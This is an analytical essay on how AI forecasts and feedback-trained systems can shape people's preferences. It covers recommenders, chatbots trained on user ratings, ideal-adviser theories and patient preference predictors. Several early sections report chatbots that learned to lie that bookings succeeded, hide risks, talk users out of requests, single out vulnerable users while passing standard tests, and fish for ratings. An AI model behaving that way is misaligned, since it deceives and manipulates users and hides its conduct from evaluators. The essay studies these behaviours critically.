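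A much simpler recommender got about as many clicks. It picked sources at random for the first third of the sequence and then kept to the one that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced tampering even though tampering gained almost nothing. The result also suggests that a company could stop tampering and lose few clicks, at least in this simulation. They acknowledge that the simulation is highly simplified, and its most important part, the way people become polarized, was an assumption. The simulation shows that a learning system can discover and exploit such a weakness, but not that real users have it.

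### Language models trained on users' approval

A chatbot can influence people more directly than a news feed, because it can give reasons, leave out drawbacks and respond to doubts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to earn positive ratings from users simulated by other language models.

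In one scenario from Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked a chatbot whether they should do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterward. During training, the chatbot learned to leave out negative consequences, and many more users went ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic. The result also shows that the simulated users' choices changed, but not necessarily what they wanted.

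Another scenario is closer to talking Ana out of a job. Users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking system failed. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot told them about the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which left them no reason to complain about not getting a ticket. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

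This sort of influence may work on only some users. In simulated therapy conversations, the researchers had 2% of users reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behavior, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same after this training as before. A company that checked only average behavior could easily miss the problem.

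*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) describes a different pattern in models trained for user satisfaction. The models could still tell users who were at fault from users who weren't, but they became more willing to endorse both, even when users explicitly asked for the opposite. If most people like hearing that their plans are good, an assistant trained on their satisfaction might praise Ana's plan to move even after she asked for criticism.

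Meta has tried similar training with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. They then used its predictions as part of the reward when training the chatbot, and compared three versions in a live test with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
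|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts remained rare, rising from about 1 in 1,000 replies to 1.28 in 1,000 in the most heavily trained version. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The heavily trained chatbot began to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, in some cases on every turn.

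The live test shows that training on a forecast of people's reactions can make a system create situations in which people react well. Han and colleagues didn't measure lasting preferences, so more hearts could mean that the chatbot had changed what people wanted from it, or only that people liked the warmer replies. The strongest evidence that systems learn to change people to get a better score still comes from simulations.

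### Whether influence makes people predictable

Nora Ammann argues in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* that a predictor rewarded for accuracy might gradually make people simpler. A firm with a lot of power over its users can steer them as well as forecast them. Predictable users are more profitable, for instance because they are easier to advertise to, so she expects such firms to push people's values toward whatever is easy to predict. For example, an AI assistant might score better if its user always wanted a burger and fries and lost interest in trying new dishes. Ammann considers such changes illegitimate because people don't direct them and can't easily reverse them.

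Micah Carroll, who later worked on the chatbot study with Williams, disagreed with parts of this in a comment on her post. He pointed out that a system can gain by making people less predictable. Suppose the app raises Ana's chance of clicking on a certain kind of video from 10% to 50%. The app gets five times as many clicks on these videos, but whether she will click on any one of them is now as uncertain as it can be.

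Carroll also wrote that most recommenders were "myopic", meaning they chose whatever was most likely to get an immediate response. Clickbait may get a click now and make a person harder to predict later. In his view, when such systems make people's tastes more alike, the change is an accidental side effect, much like the effects of introducing television. He thought most people's concern about AI was instead with systems that learn to change people because doing so helps the systems reach their objective.

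Carroll considered reinforcement learning a better framework than performative prediction. Performative power concerns what a firm could do in a single step, whereas values change over many interactions. Training for long-term reward automatically takes people's reactions into account. He added that focusing on profit-seeking firms could mislead, because a benevolent firm would face the same problem. Nobody knows how to specify exactly which changes in a person's values are acceptable, so a system trained on an imperfect specification could learn to cause unacceptable ones.

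Ammann agreed with most of this. She clarified that the pressure toward predictability comes from performative prediction combined with the economic setting in which firms use it. But she argued that whether influence is a side effect depends on what one includes in the system doing the optimising. A recommender may be myopic while the company around it, or an economy that relies heavily on AI, selects for long-term influence. She also doubted that anyone could reliably keep AI systems out of that economic setting.

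Carroll is right that influence need not make people predictable. Squared error directly rewards predictability, but a reward based on clicks does not. He is also right that reinforcement learning is the more general framework, though the calculation for Ana's group shows that an incentive to influence people can arise in a single step when they respond before the company scores the forecast. In the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, selection among models revealed an incentive that the models' own training had hidden, which supports Ammann's point about boundaries.

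Recommenders have also changed since the exchange. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a widely deployed system trained by reinforcement learning on real users' responses, which increased watch time by 0.61% in live tests. Such training may target only the next response, so it doesn't necessarily involve planning ahead. The report also argues that real feedback reduces the risk of a system exploiting flaws in its reward, because the feedback directly reflects what users prefer. That is a good reason to trust real feedback more than another model's guess about users, but it doesn't protect against a system that earns better feedback by changing what users prefer.

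### Teaching people to answer as a model assumes

Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between two examples of behavior. To interpret these choices, they assume a preference model, a mathematical description of how people's underlying values lead them to pick one example over the other. If people's choices don't fit the model, the system learns the wrong values. The usual remedy is a better preference model, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the model instead.

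Participants learned a simple game in which a delivery vehicle gains and loses points as it moves around a grid, then compared pairs of short routes. Under one preference model, *partial return*, people prefer the route that has collected more points so far. Under another, *regret*, they prefer the route with better decisions. The models can predict different preferences, for instance when one vehicle picks up a coin while the other heads straight for a much larger prize.

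Showing people the relevant number for each route brought their choices closer to the intended model, in groups of about 40. Teaching people to calculate the number themselves also did this, in groups of ten. When people learned a rule in one game and then judged routes in another, only the training in partial return clearly affected their choices. The researchers suspect that working out regret made people tired.

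The wording of the question also mattered a little. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices toward partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect. In a version of the game with chance, a question meant to encourage a third model significantly moved choices toward regret instead. These comparisons had only nine or ten people per group, so the exact pattern may not hold up, but a designer can't assume that a new question will have only the intended effect.

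Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people expressed their preferences, not what they valued. This was plausible in their game because everyone had learned the same point values and nobody had a personal stake in where the vehicle went. Clearer instructions can also help people say what they mean. In most of the experiments, a system trained on the influenced choices recovered the game's true values more reliably, but it did worse when people had been trained in partial return within the same game.

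The researchers could check this because they had set the point values themselves. If a company coached Ana to express her wishes in the form its predictor expects, its forecasts would probably match her answers more often. But the company would have no independent record of what she values, so it couldn't tell whether its forecasts had improved or she had only learned to give the expected answers.

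## Why idealised preferences are harder to forecast than choices

An idealised preference is what a person would want with full information and unlimited time. Nobody is ever in that position, so a forecaster can't check the forecast against what the person actually chooses, as they could when forecasting a choice.

The company can test its forecast only by asking whether she has come to agree with it. As before, a yes is weak evidence that the forecast was right. A no is also weak evidence that it was wrong, because the company can always reply that she hasn't thought for long enough or doesn't know enough. If the company counts every yes as a success and excuses every no, the test can hardly ever show that the forecast was wrong.

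Randomly withholding the forecast from some people helps less with idealised preferences than with considered ones. Suppose that, after a month's thought, 70 of 100 people who saw the forecast want the job, and 40 of 100 who didn't see it do. This suggests that the forecast changed about 30 people's minds, but it can't show whether they moved closer to what they would want under ideal conditions or further from it.

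### Ideal advisers

One reason to idealise preferences is that people often want things because of false beliefs. An essay on the forum LessWrong, co-written by a user named crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it holds water, when it actually holds bleach. If she knew, she wouldn't want it. But what a fully informed version of her would want for itself isn't always what she should want. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the start time, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't want to, because it would already know.

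The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed version as an adviser. He takes an actual person, A, and imagines A+, a version of A with complete knowledge of A's psychology and circumstances, unlimited imagination and flawless reasoning about means to ends. Railton then asks, in a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if A+ were in A's position. Philosophers call accounts like this *ideal-adviser theories*.

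In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. Idealised Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want those instead. This case is easy to forecast because Lonnie already wants to feel better, the advice only adds a fact about how to do so, and he can test it by drinking some water.

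Zhuang then describes a harder case, in which a man named David is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. An outsider has no clear way to tell whether idealised David would want him to go. The outsider could rely on David's present tastes, but some people who have never listened to music would love it if they did. Or the outsider could work out what David would enjoy if he knew everything, but the actual David might feel nothing at the festival. If only idealised David could know the answer, nobody else can forecast it. Zhuang intends this as an objection to Railton's theory of value, but a predictor of idealised preferences faces the same difficulty.

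The LessWrong essay also summarises four objections that the philosopher David Sobel published in 1994. The first is that people's outlooks change, so there are many idealised Anas, one for each moment of her life, and they may give conflicting advice. The next two assume that Ana can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave her unable to judge another fairly. Her adviser would therefore have to live each life and forget it before the next, then finally remember them all. By then the adviser might have changed too much to judge them well, or might have gone mad. The last is that an adviser used to perfection might think Ana's ordinary life so limited that she would be better off dead.

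Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that people may not care what their ideal adviser wants. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a tactless person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, but she may have none herself. She may then care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would care about those of an imaginary self who loves it. Rosati also doubted that a single adviser could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness, because anyone adaptable enough to do so might have no personality left on which to base a preference between them.

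Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't show such an adviser is impossible. He suggests she might accept a more modest theory, where the adviser knows only what the person is capable of knowing. This theory would also make forecasts somewhat easier to check. If the standard were what Ana could learn in a year, her wish after a year of serious inquiry would be reasonable evidence about it, provided nobody had shown her the forecast in the meantime.

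Ideal-adviser theories leave a company with many possible targets to forecast. It could predict what Ana would advise at 30 or at 60, with more empathy or only with more facts, and her later behaviour wouldn't show if it had picked the wrong version. If the company keeps whichever version people agree with most often, it will select for persuasiveness.

### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a future superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. The AI would then act where those wishes agree.

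In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. In a harder version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and someone asks what he would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different versions of that education would probably lead to different answers.

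Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how far the person contradicts himself, as when he wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. In forecasting terms, a muddled wish has no fixed point, because each way of satisfying it makes it false. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. He would readily accept a short-distance result after an explanation, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

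Yudkowsky would let people extrapolate each other's wishes only over short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement settles the matter, because people are bad at extrapolation and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. This rule protects Fred less well from a forecaster who persuades him than from one who overrules him, since a persuasive explanation can make a long-distance extrapolation look like a short one.

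In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests the idea of full information with an extreme case. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that bounce light around in complicated patterns, for reasons he can't understand. It describes the result as a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious, and warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts that there is a fact about which of them is right. His own agreement or disagreement wouldn't reveal one, because he can't understand the mirror plan.

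The LessWrong essay points out that Yudkowsky's proposal needs less precision than Railton's theory. Railton wants to define what is good for a person, so his theory has to give a plausible answer in every case, while Yudkowsky wants a method that gets an AI close enough. The essay suggests simulating many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and letting them vote and trade like members of a parliament. This avoids Sobel's worry about conflicting voices, and nobody has to live several lives and forget them. But someone must still decide which versions get a seat, and the essay acknowledges that a random selection might leave the vote to versions who are mad. The AI can also get close enough only if there is a fact about what the person would ideally want.

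### One endpoint, several or none

How much a forecast can change an idealised preference depends on where careful reflection leads. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that Ana's wish to move is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 and her response strength is 0.2.

Suppose first that every good way of thinking about the job leads her to 80, so a forecast can change only how soon she gets there. Suppose also that each week of thought halves her remaining distance from 80. If the assistant wrongly tells her that she would end up at 0, her wish drops from 40 to 32. After about two days of thought it is back at 40, and she then follows the path she would have followed anyway, about two days late. An accurate forecast of 80 would have raised her wish to 48 and put her a little over two days ahead.

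That is reassuring only if Ana keeps thinking. If she takes the forecast as a reason to stop, she may stay at 32. And if the recruiter wants an answer tomorrow, she could lose the job by delaying even two days.

Now suppose that reflection can end in two places. If Ana's wish is above 50, thinking about the job makes her keener until she reaches 90, as she notices more reasons to go. If it is below 50, thinking about the job makes her less keen until she reaches 10. Suppose she starts at 46 and her response strength is only 0.1, at the low end of what experiments have found. A forecast of 90 raises her wish by only 4.4 points, to 50.4, but reflection then takes it to 90. Without the forecast, it would have fallen to 10.

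Anyone who starts between about 45.6 and 50 would cross the line in the same way. If starting points were spread evenly over the scale, that would be between four and five people in every hundred. The share is probably higher among those who ask an assistant what they want, because people who have nearly made up their minds have less reason to ask. This is the problem of multiple fixed points again, except that most of the change now comes from Ana's own reflection, and she can give good reasons for the result. Whether she would want to go after careful reflection then depends on which path that reflection takes. An honest forecaster would tell her so, and couldn't easily give odds because nothing determines how much weight each path should get.

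Carlsmith gives examples of how this might happen. In one, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If he reads it, he will think it opened his eyes, and if he doesn't, he will think it would have brainwashed him. The order in which people learn things may also matter, even if everyone eventually learns the same things.

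In the remaining case, there is no fact about what Ana would ideally want until she decides. Carlsmith finds this possibility attractive. He considers the view that a person should do whatever she would do with full information. Suppose Ana now has full information and asks what to do. On this view, she should do whatever she would do in her current situation, but that is what she is trying to decide. She can settle the question only by choosing, and no answer exists before she does.

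A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that this would be one more fact about his friend, who could still reject that self and the process that created it. Ana could likewise accept that the assistant has correctly forecast where her reflection would lead and still reject the result. If she instead takes the forecast as a discovery about who she really is, it helps create the preference it predicted.

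### Which case is common

Carlsmith thinks reflection might lead people to converge, though he sees no guarantee that it will, and he expects at least partial agreement. For example, few of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, even if they disagree about much else.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would converge on what they want people to do in any given circumstances. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he rejects that book's account of how reason can criticise people's basic desires and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. A forecaster can't take convergence for granted, although Smith's change of mind doesn't show that reflection fails to converge.

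There is evidence that people often form preferences as they choose, which psychologists call *constructing* them, but there may still have been a fact about the preference beforehand. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head also constructs her answer, even though the right answer was 408 before she started. To tell whether a preference is like this, researchers would need to know whether different ways of forming it lead the same person to different preferences.

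In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring this. They asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to five sessions, and the analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

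On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less so when the features were more evenly balanced. This inconsistency limits how accurate any predictor can be. If someone picks patient A eight times out of ten, the best possible forecast of her individual answers is wrong two times out of ten. A company could raise that limit by showing people forecasts that made them more consistent, whether or not they would endorse their usual answer on reflection.

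Keswani and colleagues also trained a simple model on each person's answers in each session. Some people's models came to rely on fewer features over time. These people's choices fit two explanations. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should probably ignore their later answers. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, as earlier research on constructed preferences suggests people do with practice, in which case the later answers are the better guide.

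The 153 people in the least stable group seemed to keep changing how much weight they gave each feature. Models trained on each person's answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the most stable group. The paper discusses both real changes in reasoning and random variation as explanations. Random variation deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because each session's model rests on only 60 choices, and one of the measures of change is a running total of squared differences, which can only rise. The study also lasted about two weeks at most, and the decisions were hypothetical.

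A better test would give people with similar views the same facts and arguments, in different random orders, and plenty of time to consider them. If their answers grew closer together, that would support a single endpoint. If their answers settled far apart, a forecast could probably influence where people end up. Even this test couldn't distinguish several endpoints from none, because in both cases people would give different answers and defend them.

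On present evidence, a single endpoint seems likely when the only problem is a mistake of fact, as with Fred's diamond, or when nearly every consideration favours the same option. People don't need much help from forecasters in these cases. Choices between very different lives are more likely to have several endpoints or none.

### Measuring something close

Some researchers have tried to predict what people think after deliberating, which can at least be observed. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans defines a slow judgment as one that takes a long time because it involves things like step-by-step reasoning, experiments or discussion with experts. For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people to see whether machine learning could forecast slow judgments from quicker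 ones.

The tasks in the paper had factual answers. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) gives examples such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg and whether something Mitt Romney said in 2012 was true. Ought, a research organisation that worked on the project, described the goal as helping to build systems that "predict human preferences after deliberation", but only one of the project's data-collection games was about anything like a preference. In that game, people decided how much they liked a machine learning paper.

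Evans and colleagues report that their dataset has "serious limitations", so the study establishes little about how well such forecasts work. The dataset's factual questions are also designed to have a single endpoint, since more research should bring people closer to the truth. A system that could predict what someone would conclude about whales might do much worse at predicting what she would conclude about emigration. But the method suits considered preferences well. A company could record Ana's first reaction, make a forecast without showing it to her, and compare it with what she wants after a month's thought.

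In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would *ideally* want to. They used the ratings to train two recommenders, one for each kind of preference, and tested them on 6,488 new people. The ideal-preference recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual-preference recommender was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

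The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders would have picked different articles.

| Outcome | Article matched to actual preference | Article matched to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

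People in the ideal group were also willing to pay about 19% more for the service. These results are good evidence that what people click on differs from what they would like to want, and that a recommender can learn the difference. They are weaker evidence that the ideal articles made people better off. Someone who believes sensible people read about pensions may say she would ideally read such an article and, for the same reason, say afterwards that it was time well spent. Participants also had to read the recommended article, whether or not they chose it, and rated it straight away.

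The word "ideal" also has a weaker meaning here than in Railton's theory. Participants said what they would like to want, given their present knowledge, so the recommender forecast an answer they could give. Ana's answer to the same question would be useful to her assistant, but it could be as mistaken as her other wishes. The experiment didn't test whether ideals change, either. After a year of reading worthy articles, people might have different ideals, and the recommender would then learn those.

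### When a change is acceptable

If a forecast can influence where Ana's reflection ends, the company can't judge whether that influence is acceptable just by asking whether she ended up with the right preference. Nora Ammann's test in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* is whether the person can direct the change and correct its course without serious hindrance. This rules out the video app that shifts Ana's taste without telling her. It also counts against many forecasts of idealised preferences, because when the assistant tells Ana that her doubts would disappear if she knew more, it gives her a reason to dismiss the doubts she would use to correct her course.

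The test seems too strict in other cases. Parents don't usually direct how they come to love a new baby, and most couldn't reverse it if they tried. Few people would call that change illegitimate. Ammann could reply that nobody hindered the parents, but then the test depends on an account of which influences count as hindrances.

Another test is whether the person endorses the change afterwards. Companies can easily apply it by asking Ana in a year whether she is glad she moved. But a thorough enough change can also make the person endorse it. Carlsmith imagines brainwashing that makes someone care only about paperclips and regard the process as "seeing the light". He concludes that "Self-ratification is too cheap." Later regret is more informative, because a process designed to win people's approval has failed if they still object.

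The company could instead ask the earlier Ana whether she would approve of the change. It can record her answer before showing her any forecast, so the forecast can't influence it. This would also protect the altruist from the egoist novel, if he needs protecting. But suppose a man who grew up despising people of another religion would reject in advance anything that might make him fond of them. Then he gets to know new neighbours of that religion and likes them. His earlier self would have vetoed a change that was good for him. Approval in advance isn't sufficient either, since people can agree to a process without understanding what it will do to them.

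Carlsmith also finds exceptions to the idea that an influence is suspect if it would have worked regardless of its content. People grow attached to their home town and would have grown attached to a different one, which seems harmless. And some messages might take over a person's mind because of what they say, so a different message wouldn't work.

For forecasts, Ammann's test is probably the most useful, because the company can apply it before the change is complete. It can check whether Ana knows that a forecast influences what she sees, whether she can switch it off, and whether she can easily find arguments against moving. Wishes she stated before the forecast appeared are a useful second check. Her later approval deserves the least weight, although it is the easiest for the company to collect and advertise.

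### When a self-fulfilling forecast helps

Suppose Ana has always liked the idea of singing in a choir but assumes she would hate performing. A friend tells her that she would love it after a month. She joins only because of this remark, and a month later she loves it. The forecast came true because her friend made it. Hardly anyone would object, because the friend had some grounds for the forecast, Ana risked little by joining, and she could have left if the rehearsals had bored her.

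Railton's theory includes a similar process. In Zhuang's account, Lonnie might happen to drink something clear, feel better, and gradually come to want clear liquids whenever he is ill. A good forecast can change what he wants by getting him to try something he might otherwise have found by chance, but whether he keeps the new preference then depends on his own experience.

A forecast can also draw someone's attention to a wish she already has. If a forecast leads Ana to notice that she has been looking up flats abroad for two years, she may only be noticing it sooner than she would have on her own.

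Even if there is no fact about what Ana would ideally want, a forecast may help her. It can't displace a correct answer, because none exists, and months of indecision are unpleasant and could lose her both jobs. If she would be equally content with either life, a confident "very likely" might help by getting her to commit. But "very unlikely" would have helped her just as much, so this argument doesn't support the forecast as a prediction. It also doesn't settle who should choose between the two forecasts. A company that earned a commission on house moves would have a reason to tell every undecided user to move. Each of them might be content with the result, but the company would still have decided where thousands of people live.

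The choir example suggests a more modest forecast for Ana. The assistant could tell her that it can't predict what she would want after long reflection, but that people with similar doubts often found a month in the city helpful. This forecast would influence her too, but a bad month could still put her off.

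## Forecasting the wishes of patients who cannot speak for themselves

An unconscious patient, unlike Ana, can't argue with a forecast of their wishes. Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when key medical decisions arise. Someone else, usually a close relative, must then decide for them. Doctors call this person a *surrogate*.

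In many countries, surrogates have to use *substituted judgement* rather than simply choose what they would like or what they think is best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if she had been able to, and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to decide the same way.

Some patients have written an *advance directive*, a document stating which treatments they would want if they lost the capacity to decide. It normally takes priority over other people's guesses about their wishes. But most people never write one, and many directives are too vague to settle the decision at hand.

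Surrogates misjudged the patient's wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases, according to a systematic review cited by Funer and Hempeler. They also tend to be overconfident. *I Wish I Knew* reports a Swiss survey of 667 people aged 50 or over, in which more than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes about end-of-life care rather well or very well. The share who stated those wishes correctly ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question.

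### From surveys to a digital twin

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as age, religion and education. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want. Rid and Wendler imagined doctors using the estimate to start a discussion, or treating it as either a "weak default" that holds unless a surrogate objects or a "strong default" that only compelling evidence about the patient's values can override.

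Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% said they would want such a predictor to help with decisions if a car accident incapacitated them.

Critics objected that a forecast based on people of the same age and religion ignores the patient's own reasons. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed further training a language model on material such as the patient's own emails, health records and past treatment decisions. Doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what she would want.

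Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that this solves the problem. If the patient has written about life support, a good search could find what she wrote. If she hasn't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training, which are again statistics about other people. This dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that a model might combine weak clues scattered across many messages. But relatives couldn't tell from the output whether it had done so.

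### The first prototype

The first working predictor was simpler than a digital twin. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a long-running European survey of older people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences.

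The researchers divided the data into five parts, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. Average accuracy was as high as 70.6%. All three models were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the best results matched or exceeded the accuracy typically estimated for surrogates in earlier studies.

The best model may have been only about five percentage points more accurate than a rule that forecast "yes" for everybody. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from a different sample in the same survey programme and found that 65.2% of people wanted resuscitation. If the prototype's participants were similar, the rule would have been right about 65% of the time.

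Meier and colleagues also found that only 9.3% of people correctly judged how likely a 70-year-old is to survive to hospital discharge after resuscitation outside a hospital. People who overestimated the chance were more likely to want resuscitation. The prototype therefore forecasts what people say they want, which may differ from what they would want if they knew the odds.

However, the participants answered before the models existed, so the forecasts couldn't have influenced their answers. The 70.6% therefore isn't inflated by self-fulfilling effects, as a recommender's accuracy can be.

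### Sharadin's argument

In *Predicting and Preferring*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that predictors built with machine learning raise a special moral problem. He begins with the claim that training rewards accuracy however a model achieves it. For example, a climate model's prediction of extreme warming would become more accurate if people burned as much carbon as possible. On the definition he takes from Krueger and colleagues, a predictor has an incentive to change patients' preferences if doing so would make its forecasts more accurate.

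This claim fails for a model trained once on fixed data. The Swiss prototype's forecasts during training could not change answers already in the survey, so influencing people could not have improved its score. If performance also includes accuracy in the hospital, a persuasive forecast might do better than an honest one. In that sense even a frozen model has the incentive, but nothing in its training would have made it respond to it.

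The incentive starts to matter if the hospital updates the predictor with data from people who have seen its forecasts. If the hospital keeps whichever version best matches what patients later say, it may select one that changes their minds, just as a company can when it chooses between recommenders by viewing time. This could happen with a traditional statistical model as well as a neural network, so the problem comes more from how people select and update a predictor than from machine learning itself.

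Sharadin's next premise is that forecasts can shape preferences. He cites research on nudging and on the "mere exposure" effect, in which people come to like things because they have encountered them before. Experiments with films and jokes also support the premise, although much of the observed shift may be in what people report rather than in what they prefer. None of these experiments involved medical treatment, where people may be harder to sway because the stakes are high, or easier to sway because they have never thought about what they would want.

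He then argues that shaping a patient's preferences for the sake of accuracy is wrong. In his example, a model called Happy Patient predicts that a patient will prefer radiation to surgery, which is equally effective, but the patient says he wants surgery. The doctor complains that the patient is ruining the model's accuracy score and offers him gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps. Doctors may sometimes try to change a patient's mind, for instance to persuade a Christian Scientist to accept a blood transfusion, but they need a reason such as the patient's health, and improving a model's score does not count as one.

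That seems right, but Sharadin objects only to influence *as a means* to accuracy. He accepts that any predictor in use may change some preferences as a side effect, and thinks forbidding this would be too strict. Yet a patient who gives up a treatment because of a groundless forecast is no better off if nobody rewarded the predictor for persuading him. Even if a hospital removed every incentive for its predictor to influence patients, it would still need to measure how much its forecasts change what patients want.

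The last premise is that nobody can assure us a given model lacks the incentive. Sharadin says the machine learning literature contains no proposals for identifying when a model would lack it. He concludes that ethics boards should block research involving patients until someone can give that assurance.

Training on fixed data provides at least part of this assurance. A developer could train only on answers from people who had seen no forecast, freeze the model, and never choose between versions by how well they match the answers of people who had seen one. An ethics board could check this from the developer's procedures, without understanding how the model works. The assurance is weaker for a digital twin, because companies often train the underlying language model on users' approval, and in simulations such training has taught chatbots to manipulate people. Sharadin's argument therefore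 gives a board good reason to refuse a predictor that keeps learning from the people it influences, but much less reason to refuse a trial of a frozen model like the Swiss one.

### Relatives and doctors who read the forecast

The patient in Sharadin's example can say what he wants, so nobody needs to predict it. An unconscious patient can't read a forecast of her wishes, so the forecast can't change them, but it can change what her daughter believes they are.

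Suppose a daughter thinks her mother would want to stay on a ventilator, but a predictor gives a 70% chance that the mother would refuse. The daughter defers to the forecast, and the doctors withdraw treatment. The hospital's records show that the family agreed with the forecast. If the mother dies, nobody can ask her what she wanted. If the hospital counts relatives' agreement as accuracy and uses it to improve the predictor, it will reward forecasts that persuade relatives.

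Asking patients after they recover only partly solves the problem. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of related prediction methods, notes that survivors judge their treatment with hindsight and that only a minority regret it. A patient might therefore approve of whichever decision her family made, so the forecast would look correct either way.

Relatives may find a forecast hard to resist. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) argue that if a personalised predictor worked well, surrogates and doctors might have a moral or legal duty to follow it. The predictor's writing style could add to the pressure. Marchegiani imagines a digital twin that writes "please just let me go" in the patient's style. A family who recognised the voice might assume that the patient had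 this wish, even if the model had no relevant data.

An anonymous reviewer of *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) warned that surrogates might feel obliged to use even an optional predictor, and that its influence could become widespread and hard to measure. In a footnote, Earp and colleagues agree that this is possible and recommend starting with small, carefully controlled studies that record whether people feel pressure to defer to the predictor.

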